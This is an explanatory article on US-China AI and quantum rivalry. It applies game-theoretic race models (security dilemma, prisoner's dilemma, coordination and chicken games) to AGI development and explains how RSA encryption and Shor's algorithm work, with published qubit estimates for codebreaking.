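# Why the United States and China escalate over AI and quantum computing, and how rational moves can make both less safe

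## What are the two countries competing for, and what does it mean to call escalation rational?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both spend heavily on quantum computers. These machines use the physics of very small particles to solve some problems that ordinary computers cannot. Each government expects these technologies to matter for spying, attacking computer networks and commanding armed forces, and each fears that the other will master them first. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers one explanation of how that fear can drive both into a faster and more dangerous contest than either wants.

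Both governments say they want stability. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

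The same governments keep taking steps that alarm each other. Trump told reporters after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI. His Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese firms that autumn, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. At least seven Chinese university laboratories that support the People's Liberation Army have tried to obtain advanced chips from Nvidia, the American chip designer, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). Bad faith or confusion could explain these steps, but game theory can explain them without either. Each step may be the best that a government can do, given what it believes about the other.

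### Rational choices and what they can lead to

In game theory, a choice is rational if it is a best response, meaning that it serves a player best given what that player expects the other to do. A choice can be rational even if that expectation is false. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. Given that belief, it was reasonable for the United States to speed up its own programmes, as it did. But satellite photographs taken by 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of such missiles.

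An equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. For example, two bakeries on the same street may both open on Sundays, even though both owners would rather have the day off, because an owner who closed alone would lose customers to the other. So an equilibrium can last even when it is bad for both players.

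Escalation means intensifying a contest, and it can take two forms. Competitive escalation means developing technology faster or with more risk, as when President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. Crisis escalation means moving closer to the use of force, as when President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade on Cuba in October 1962. A government can have good reasons for competitive escalation without having any for crisis escalation.

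Each country fears that the other will gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will before its rival can recover or retaliate. Britain had such a lead in its war against Qing China from 1839 to 1842. Its steamships could carry heavy guns up Chinese rivers, the Qing navy could not counter them, and the court signed Britain's terms long before it could build a navy that could. Few leads are decisive, and a state can be well ahead in a technology without being able to dictate terms to others.

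Strategists also distinguish two kinds of stability. Arms-race stability means neither side has a strong incentive to build up its forces faster in peacetime. Britain and Germany lacked it before 1914, when new German battleships gave Britain a reason to build more of its own. Crisis stability means neither side has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis. Missile submarines help provide it because an enemy that cannot find them cannot destroy them, and so gains little by striking first. One kind of stability can exist without the other. During the Cold War, the superpowers kept adding warheads for decades while their submarines made a first strike look suicidal.

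Most models of this rivalry treat the United States and China as single actors, each with one set of aims and beliefs. This simplification keeps the logic short enough to check, but it hides disagreements within each country. In 2026, for example, Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, vowed to slow the company's development of the most advanced AI models and called for more regulation, and Trump rejected the call, The Straits Times reported.

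### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe, and the rival responds. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950, and Robert Jervis gave it its standard form in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A state that fears attack buys arms. Its rival sees the arms but cannot be sure of the motive, and even a rival that trusts the current government cannot be sure of the next one. So the rival arms too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both can end up poorer and less safe even if neither wants a war.

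Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he divided into a question about money and a question about timing. The money question, which bears on arms-race stability, is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces fit for attack. Suppose, for illustration, that one state spends $10 billion on such forces. If its rival needs $30 billion of defences to offset them, the rival will find it cheaper to build $10 billion of attacking forces of its own, and an arms race begins. If $5 billion of defences is enough, the rival can protect itself without threatening anyone. The timing question, which bears on crisis stability, is whether a state with the forces it already has does better by striking first or by absorbing the first strike.

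The other variable is whether attack and defence can be told apart. A fortress cannot march on a neighbour's capital, so building one sends a fairly clear message. Many weapons are harder to read. Anti-aircraft missiles look like purely defensive equipment, yet in 1973 Egypt used them to shield the army that it sent across the Suez Canal to attack Israeli positions. Jervis combined the two variables into four situations:

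| | Attack has the upper hand | Defence has the upper hand |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | The most dangerous case: a state can protect itself only by threatening others | A dilemma remains, but states can often make themselves safe without frightening each other much |
| **Attack and defence look different** | States can signal peaceful aims by what they buy, though an aggressor has good prospects | The safest case: a peaceful state can protect itself and show that it is peaceful |

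AI belongs in the upper row for most purposes. The same chips can train an office assistant or a targeting system, and a program that finds software flaws helps both engineers who repair them and spies who exploit them. Chinese officials have reportedly worried that Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber skills, could be used as a weapon against China. Even a true American assurance that Mythos exists to help defenders would not settle the matter, because the same skills can be used to attack. The column is harder to determine and may differ from one technology to another.

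### Three leads that each side fears

A large enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that much of today's encryption relies on, which would let its owner read protected messages and forge digital signatures. The first owner could also read old secrets, because intelligence services can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. Ferrazzini (2025) discusses this practice, known as "harvest now, decrypt later", in *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics*.

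In cyber operations, AI systems can find weaknesses in software and write the code that exploits them. The state that finds a weakness first can use it to enter a rival's networks before anyone fixes it, and can leave hidden access for later.

Speed of command depends on letting software recommend or make decisions that officers used to make, from picking out targets to moving forces. If one side can see, decide and fire in minutes while the other needs hours, the faster side might win an engagement before the slower side gives its first order.

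In each case the benefit comes from being ahead at a particular moment, and it shrinks once the rival catches up, repairs its software or changes its encryption. A country with a short lead is therefore tempted to use it while it lasts. How many months ahead it is also matters for more than prestige.

### Where the two countries stood in 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmark tests into a single index of what AI models can do. In its data through December 2025, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

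In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used a statistical method from school testing that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The method assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

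In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro had matched American models that were only about two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro came within a few points of GPT-5.5 because both scored near full marks. On a programming test that CAISI had built and never published, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Unpublished tests are the better guide because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have not seen.

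A later Chinese model came closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched the overall ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and, in cyber tasks, matched an American model only four months older than itself. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so the overall lag was about six months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 for the best open-weight models, whose inner settings anyone may download. Many of these models are Chinese, but some are American, so the figure only roughly indicates China's lag.

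The percentage gap between the best American and Chinese models varies widely with the measure used. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. Bloomberg Intelligence used scores from one set of tests, 81.1 for DeepSeek's best model and 83.4 for Anthropic's. A month later, Tom's Hardware cited another index, recently revised, on which the best American model had 65 points and the best Chinese model 47, which works out to a gap of 28%. Neither percentage can be converted into months, which are more useful for judging a race. The 2026 estimates from CAISI and Epoch range from four to eight months.

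China's disadvantage looks larger in computing power. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip offers two petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second) at the low precision used to run AI models, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 offers 50, according to Tom's Hardware. These are peak figures for single chips, not measures of each country's total computing power. China could make up some of the difference by linking more of the weaker chips, and it has the electricity to run them, since it generates about twice as much as the United States. But Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that electricity cannot replace the advanced chips and memory in which China remains far behind. The United States also has plentiful private money for AI. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's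 *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026).

Quantum computers are harder to rank, because the number of qubits, their basic units, means little without the error rate. In the clearest public comparison, Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, and the Zuchongzhi 3.0 chip, which Chinese scientists presented in March 2025, each had 105 qubits. This suggests that the two programmes were of similar scale at the time, but the comparison leaves out secret work and is too old to settle who was ahead in 2026. Ferrazzini, writing in December 2025, described existing machines as error-prone prototypes and cited analysts who expected codebreaking ability around 2035. He credited China with pioneering quantum-secured communication networks, which protect messages but do not help break an enemy's codes.

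Trump said in September that the United States was ahead in AI by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". CAISI, which is part of his own administration, estimates eight months. David Sacks, formerly his chief AI adviser, had said in June that the lead was six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). No published measurement supports a year as the minimum, but Trump could still be right if American companies hold much stronger private models than their Chinese rivals do, since the public estimates rest mainly on released models. In China, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported the 3% figure and called it the lowest on record.

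Confidence like Trump's might make restraint easier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it gives the president more freedom to approve discussions with Beijing. Amodei has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows, so a twelve-month lead would let them slow down three times as much as a four-month one. Qian, who is more doubtful that confidence makes restraint easier, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a bigger lead was always better. If officials think that way, a new measurement that doubled the estimated American lead would give them little reason to slow down.

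## Why does racing look like the best answer to a rival who might race?

A government that wants to slow down has to guess what its rival will do in the meantime. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, model this problem as a game simple enough to solve by hand in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means software that could take over the thinking in most economic and military work.

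### A race between two states

Two states each choose a pace of AGI development without knowing the other's choice. At the baseline pace, a state tries to build AGI while keeping up its precautions. At the accelerated pace, it goes faster by putting less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one state will build AGI first and receive a benefit A, which covers everything it expects to gain from being first. The other receives a benefit B from using the technology once it spreads.

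If both states choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the restrained state comes first with probability x, which is less than 0.5. And if either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, the shared risk cost. It stands for such things as an AI system that nobody can control, new weapons of mass destruction in the hands of amateurs, or a conflict between great powers. Both states bear c in full even if only one of them raced, and even if the restrained one happened to win. These are a state's expected payoffs:

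| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **State races** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose the rival holds back. By racing, a state raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Coming first instead of second is worth A − B. The first-mover gain, r, is therefore:

r = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

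If the rival races, the state can raise its chance from x to 0.5 by racing too. This is the same increase as before, so it is also worth r. The harm c will happen whether or not the state joins in, so the state gains r without causing any additional harm. Racing is therefore always the best response to a rival that races. If the rival holds back, racing causes a harm that would not otherwise have happened, so the best response depends on whether r is larger than c.

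For illustration, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. Then r is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table shows one state's payoffs for a small and a large shared risk cost:

| | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 60 | 60 |
| **It races alone** | 66 | 51 |
| **It holds back alone** | 34 | 19 |
| **Both race** | 50 | 35 |

When c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a state gets 66 by racing and 60 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 50 by racing and 34 by holding back. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 50, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. Promising to hold back would not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

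When c is 25, racing against a restrained rival brings 51, less than the 60 from holding back. This is a coordination game, with one equilibrium where both states hold back and another where both race. A state that is sure of its rival's restraint has no reason to cheat, but one that expects its rival to race should race too, because racing then brings 35 rather than 19.

One state will get A and the other B whatever they do, so their combined benefit is always 120. Racing only changes which state is likely to get the larger share. If either races, the pair loses 2c, which is 20 in the first case and 50 in the second. When both race, each has the same even chance of winning as when both hold back, but each also takes on the shared risk.

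### How much trust restraint requires

In the coordination game, holding back is a state's better choice only if it has enough confidence that its rival will hold back too. Abraham and colleagues do not calculate how much, but we can derive it from their payoffs. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. A state that holds back gives up r whatever the rival does, but it avoids c only if the rival also holds back, so on average it avoids q × c. Holding back is better when q × c is greater than r, so q must be greater than r divided by c, which is the required level of trust.

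With r at 16 and c at 25, required trust is 0.64. Two governments could both prefer mutual restraint and think the other will probably hold back, yet still race because they put the probability at only 60%. With c at 10, r/c is 1.6, so no amount of trust is enough. A government that considers its rival's choice a coin toss will hold back only if c is more than twice r, which here means above 32.

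Writers on AI disagree about which of the two games the great powers are in. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is so dangerous that it must be a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a state's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula has no term for a disaster that hurts both, because the paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and losing control of AI as a later one. The dilemma follows from this definition of security, under which a state that slows down alone can only lose. The underlying disagreement between the two works is about how large c is compared with r, which game theory cannot settle.

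A large cost of catastrophe, c, may also fail to deter states that are already racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) studies a race in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. Because c then appears in a state's payoff whether or not it waits, it cancels out of the decision. As the possible catastrophe gets worse, more deployments are not worth the risk, but the racers go ahead with them anyway. Tan presents this as a contrast with the RAND result, but the two are compatible. Tan's racers are in the right-hand column of the RAND payoff table, where trust is zero and c makes no difference. Both results depend on the assumption that a state cannot make the world safer by holding back alone.

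### When the game repeats

Governments can change their plans from year to year, so Abraham and colleagues also studied a version with many rounds. In each round, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving and ending the game. Otherwise, both states collect interim returns, the benefits of their progress so far, and choose again.

When states face the same choice repeatedly, each can threaten to punish the other for cheating. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, each state holds back as long as the other does, but if one races, both race from then on. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a racer anyway.

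The effect is easiest to see if interim returns are the same at either pace. A state that cheats then gains r only if AGI arrives in that same round, before its rival responds. After that both race, their chances are even again, and c is certain to follow when AGI arrives. So restraint holds if c is greater than r multiplied by the chance of a breakthrough in one round. With r at 16 and c at 10, a single game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race, but the threat to race in response sustains restraint as long as that chance is below 62.5%. If the chance is 10%, cheating brings an expected gain of 1.6 and a loss of 10. A round is best understood as the time a state needs to notice that its rival has sped up and to respond.

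Benefits that arrive before AGI can undo this restraint. Suppose a state that races while its rival holds back also gains 10 extra points of commercial or military benefit in any round that ends without AGI. If each round has a 90% chance of ending that way, the expected gain from cheating rises by 9 points, from 1.6 to 10.6, and restraint fails.

A deeper problem is that the game can end. A country that breaks a trade agreement can expect retaliation the next year, but nobody can punish a state that cheats and reaches AGI. The threat of retaliation therefore weakens as a breakthrough looks more likely. It can also fail years earlier. Suppose both governments are sure that by 2035 the breakthrough will be so close that each will race. In 2034, the threat of racing the next year has no effect, because both will race then anyway. If r is greater than c, both will race in 2034 as well, and the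 same reasoning applies to 2033 and every year before it. If c is greater than r, restraint can last to the end, provided each side trusts the other.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a wider range of outcomes in a contest that does not end with a breakthrough. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, while society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a steady rate. When the leading firm's AI exceeds what society can handle safely, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. That risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is moderate, either racing or slowing down can be an equilibrium, as in the coordination game. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader that pauses reduces its own risk even if its rival keeps going.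 Fudenberg and Koh modelled profit-seeking companies, but they think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

They also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time. The longer a firm can hide its cheating, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

### What happens when each side knows the other's progress

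Information about a rival can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of AI competition. Each team's skill is drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and the team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, so giving up safety raises its score, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, there is a 20% chance that its AI causes a disaster.

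A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 minus a number that Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 1, losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 a team does not care who wins. Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous in this model, and usually makes it safer, for the same reason that a smaller gap between A and B lowers r in the RAND model. What each team knows matters too. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams, using illustrative values:

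| | Teams know nobody's skill | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, skill up to 3** | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| **Enmity 0.5, skill up to 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, the danger doubles when teams also know their rival's skill. A team that knows only its own skill takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too, which is unlikely. When both teams' skill levels are public, two strong teams also cut corners if they are close in skill. In the second row, enmity is lower, so a smaller lead is enough to make the leader careful, and teams that can see such a lead relax. Ignorance is safest in both rows because a team that does not know whether it is ahead has less reason to gamble.

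In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because skipping precautions then raises a state's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. In one of their worked examples, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities made the race safer when decisiveness was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above. At a decisiveness of 6, a state wins about 65% of the time if its lead is a tenth of what it could gain by dropping all its precautions.

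Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with Cold War cases. During the missile scare of the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the Americans would give up. The Americans could not check the claim and built faster instead. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in public view. The launch showed that the two countries were close, and the Americans rushed to launch their own within four months. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret from the 1970s and did not set off a race with its rivals.

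The history of the atomic bomb fits the argument about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans had a much clearer idea of what a bomb would take. They spent heavily on the project, and in 1945 they carried out the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. These cases show how the mechanism could work, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and the countries differed in many ways other than what they knew.

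Published estimates that put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones could therefore either encourage the United States and China to gamble or discourage them. Both governments could conclude that they are close enough to gamble if a few months will decide who dominates, but they may be less willing to do so if whoever comes second can catch up. The case for openness is stronger once two states have agreed to hold back, because each then needs to see whether the other is cheating.

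### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

The RAND model gives both states the same chance of winning at the same pace. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allowed one to be ahead. Their study is a preprint that has not been through peer review. Each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built. Four outcomes are possible:

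| Outcome | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| **Preemption** | Both race |
| **Trust** | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
| **Safe Harmony** | Both pause |
| **Subversion** | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

Which outcome occurs depends on how much harm losing control would do relative to the value of a safe win. In a winner-take-all contest between two evenly matched states, where luck plays a small part, the formulas give Preemption if that harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. They give Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times, and Safe Harmony if it is higher.

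Suppose that one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both go at the same pace. Preemption now occurs only when the harm from losing control is less than about 1.4 times the value of a safe win, and Safe Harmony starts at about 3.6 times. Subversion lies between the two. If the harm is twice the value of a safe win, for example, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, and that gain is large enough for it to accept the danger. The leader could race as well and get back to 88%, but then it would run the 15% risk itself. It does better to pause, since it still wins 62% of the time and those wins are safe.

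The RAND model cannot produce this outcome because it assumes that a state that holds back suffers the full harm whenever its rival races, even if the restrained state wins. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, only the winner's choice creates danger, so a leader can protect itself by being careful. This difference also explains Safe Harmony, where at least one side would pause even if the other raced, and the other then does best to pause too. It also limits Tan's cancellation, since the harm from a disaster no longer cancels out of a state's decision if that state can make disaster less likely by being careful on its own.

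The laggard's choice also depends on how hostile the two sides are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that between moderate adversaries, a laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues, describing that work, add that a larger gap between leader and laggard raises the risk between bitter enemies but lowers it between milder ones. The Subversion example above assumes the most hostile case, in which the loser gets nothing.

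A leader that wants to pause must also know how long it can stop and still remain ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes this time from the follower's lag, using the example of a follower that starts six months behind and works at full speed. The pause may have to be shorter than the lag, because a follower with growing computing power and some of the leader's methods may make the same progress faster than the leader did. An eight-month American lead would therefore not necessarily allow an eight-month pause.

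Roussel and colleagues are hopeful that both powers will come to see a pause as in their own interest. They argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing warnings from researchers, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. This shows that concern has spread, but it is weak evidence of how leaders in Washington or Beijing would weigh a disaster against coming second. The 15% risk is also only a rough judgement based on surveys of researchers.

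### Differing beliefs, smaller prizes and growing risk

Abraham and colleagues assume that both states see the same benefits and dangers. If one government instead puts c at 25 and the other at 10, with r still at 16, the less worried government will race whatever the other does. The more worried one can foresee this, so it races too and ends up with 35 by its own estimate, when it could have had 60.

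Doubt about the other side's beliefs can have the same effect. Suppose both governments put c at 25, but each sees a 40% chance that the other puts it at only 10. Each then sees at most a 60% chance that the other will show restraint. That is below the required 64%, so both race even though they agree about the danger.

The size of the prize matters just as much. If the state that finishes second gets more of the benefits and B rises from 20 to 60, r falls from 16 to 8. With c at 10, the prisoner's dilemma then becomes a coordination game with a required trust of 0.8. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that it is far from clear that the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the loser. Abraham and colleagues note that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about inventing the most advanced models. If so, B is closer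 to A for China, and China gains less by racing than an American planner might assume. If copying were easy enough to make second place the better position, r would be negative and neither side would have a reason to hurry.

The RAND model also uses the same harm, c, whether one state races or both do. Suppose instead that a lone racer causes a harm of 10, but two racers cause a harm of 30 because each responds to the other by dropping more precautions. With the other numbers unchanged, a state gets 60 if both hold back, 66 if it races alone, 34 if it holds back alone and 30 if both race. Each state now does best by doing the opposite of its rival. This is the game of chicken, named after drivers who speed towards each other to see who will swerve. Each government wants to convince the other that it will never slow down, so that the other gives way, but if neither gives way, both get the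 worst result.

A large enough increase in risk can end the race. If one racer causes a harm of 25 and two cause 50, a state whose rival races gets 10 by racing and 19 by holding back. It therefore prefers to hold back, as it does when its rival holds back. In general, racing stops being the best response to a rival that races once the second racer adds more harm than r.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled a danger that rises with speed, though for companies rather than countries. In his main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace for all three, the same progress would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe. If one company slowed down alone, the others would slow only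 part of the way, and the benefit would be much smaller.

Gan also asked whether the companies race mainly to win the prize or because each ignores the harm it does to the others. Removing the contest for first place closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The share falls to 69% if the starting chance of catastrophe is 25%, and lower still if the companies first take the full harm into account. His inputs come from another group's scenario, so the figures show how the two causes interact but can't be used to predict an actual risk.

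### From general AI to codebreaking and military command

These models have to be extended to cover codebreaking, cyber operations or military command. The RAND model is about a single invention that is dangerous in itself and ends the contest when it arrives. Armstrong and colleagues say their model can describe other technology races in which the first to finish gains a large advantage, and Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote theirs for any powerful and dangerous new military technology. None of the models includes sabotage or attacks on a rival, which would give a state that is behind another way to avoid losing.

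The value of c could vary most from one technology to another. A quantum computer that breaks codes cannot escape its owner's control, and building one in a hurry mainly risks wasting money. If c is close to zero, even a small r makes racing the best choice. With military decision software, though, the harm both sides would share is an accidental war. That harm could be much larger once both have handed decisions to machines, which would bring the contest closer to the game of chicken.

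## What would a secret lead in quantum codebreaking be worth?

A codebreaking quantum computer poses little danger to both sides at once, so the case for racing to build one rests almost entirely on what its first owner would gain. That gain depends on how many messages the machine can decrypt and how long the rival keeps using encryption the machine can break.

### The arithmetic behind public keys

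Older ciphers lock and unlock a message with the same key. Both sides must have the key in advance, and an enemy can capture it. In the Second World War, the Allies seized key lists from German ships. Public-key encryption, which British intelligence and American academics invented separately in the 1970s, avoids this problem by using two keys. A person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps the other private. Only the private key can unlock the message. It can also produce a digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key. Computers use these methods to agree on a temporary shared key at the start of a conversation, and to check that a website, an order or a software update is genuine.

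RSA, the best-known method, works because multiplying two numbers is much easier than recovering them from the result. In a toy version, the owner multiplies the primes 3 and 11 to get 33, then publishes 33 and the number 3. Someone who wants to send the number 4 cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. The private key is 7, and anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate it. They work out (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), which is 20, and then find a number that, multiplied by the published 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Seven works because 3 × 7 is 21.

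Anyone can split 33 into its primes, but the number in RSA-2048, a common encryption standard, has up to 617 digits. The political scientist Jon Lindsay notes in *Surviving the Quantum Cryptocalypse* (2020) that a typical desktop computer would need more than six quadrillion years to split it. Elliptic-curve encryption instead starts from a known point on a curve and applies a kind of addition a secret number of times. The end point is public, but ordinary computers have no fast way to recover the secret number.

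### How a quantum computer would undo it

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way to turn factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 33, for example, one can start with 5 and divide its successive powers by 33. The remainders are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and then the same ten repeat. The remainder halfway through is 23. Its neighbour 22 shares the factor 11 with 33, and its other neighbour, 24, shares the factor 3. These are the two secret primes. Some starting numbers fail, and then one tries another.

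For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can put its qubits into a combination of many powers and calculate all their remainders together. Reading the result directly would give only one random remainder. Shor's algorithm first makes the possibilities interfere like waves, so that most of those that do not fit the pattern's length cancel out. A measurement then gives a number from which an ordinary computer can work out the length. A similar method breaks elliptic curves. Ciphers that use one shared key have no such pattern to exploit, and quantum computers have only a modest advantage against them.

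The main obstacle is errors in quantum operations. Designers usually assume that about one operation in 1,000 goes wrong. At that rate, a run of 1,000 operations would finish without a mistake 37% of the time, and a run of 10,000 would do so about once in 22,000 attempts. Breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of operations, and *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026) puts the tolerable error rate below one in ten trillion.

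Engineers deal with this by spreading the information in one "logical" qubit across many physical qubits. They repeatedly check whether groups of physical qubits agree, which reveals where an error occurred without disturbing the calculation. Breaking RSA-2048 takes only about 1,300 logical qubits, but in standard designs each one needs hundreds of physical qubits to protect it. The computer also needs many more physical qubits to prepare the special states that the hardest operations use up.

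### The machine keeps getting smaller on paper

Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that factoring one such integer would take 20 million physical qubits. They assumed a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours and one operation in 1,000 fails. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, kept those assumptions and lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, though with a longer run. The reduction came from approximate arithmetic that needs less memory, denser storage for idle qubits and a more efficient way to prepare the special states the computation needs.

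Elliptic curves are an easier target because their keys are almost ten times shorter at a similar level of security. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, most of them at Google, estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break the curve that protects Bitcoin in about 20 minutes. It would need about nine minutes if it had done half the work in advance.

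The lowest estimates depend on hardware that nobody has yet built at scale. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) designed a machine around "cat qubits", which resist one of the two main kinds of error and so need less correction. They assumed that a qubit would go about 100 years without that error. Their company, Alice & Bob, has achieved 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. If a qubit goes only an hour without the error, the machine needs about 45,000 qubits, twice as many as under the 100-year assumption. Alice & Bob makes cat qubits, so it has an interest in the result, which has not been peer reviewed.

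| Estimate | Code | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 9 to 23 minutes |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 cat qubits | 3.14 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 30,000 cat qubits | 1 hour |

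Another approach uses single atoms, held in place by lasers, as qubits. According to Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits*, a March 2026 preprint put the minimum for codebreaking at 10,000 of these qubits. But these machines are slow, and one with 26,000 qubits might take seven months to break a single RSA key.

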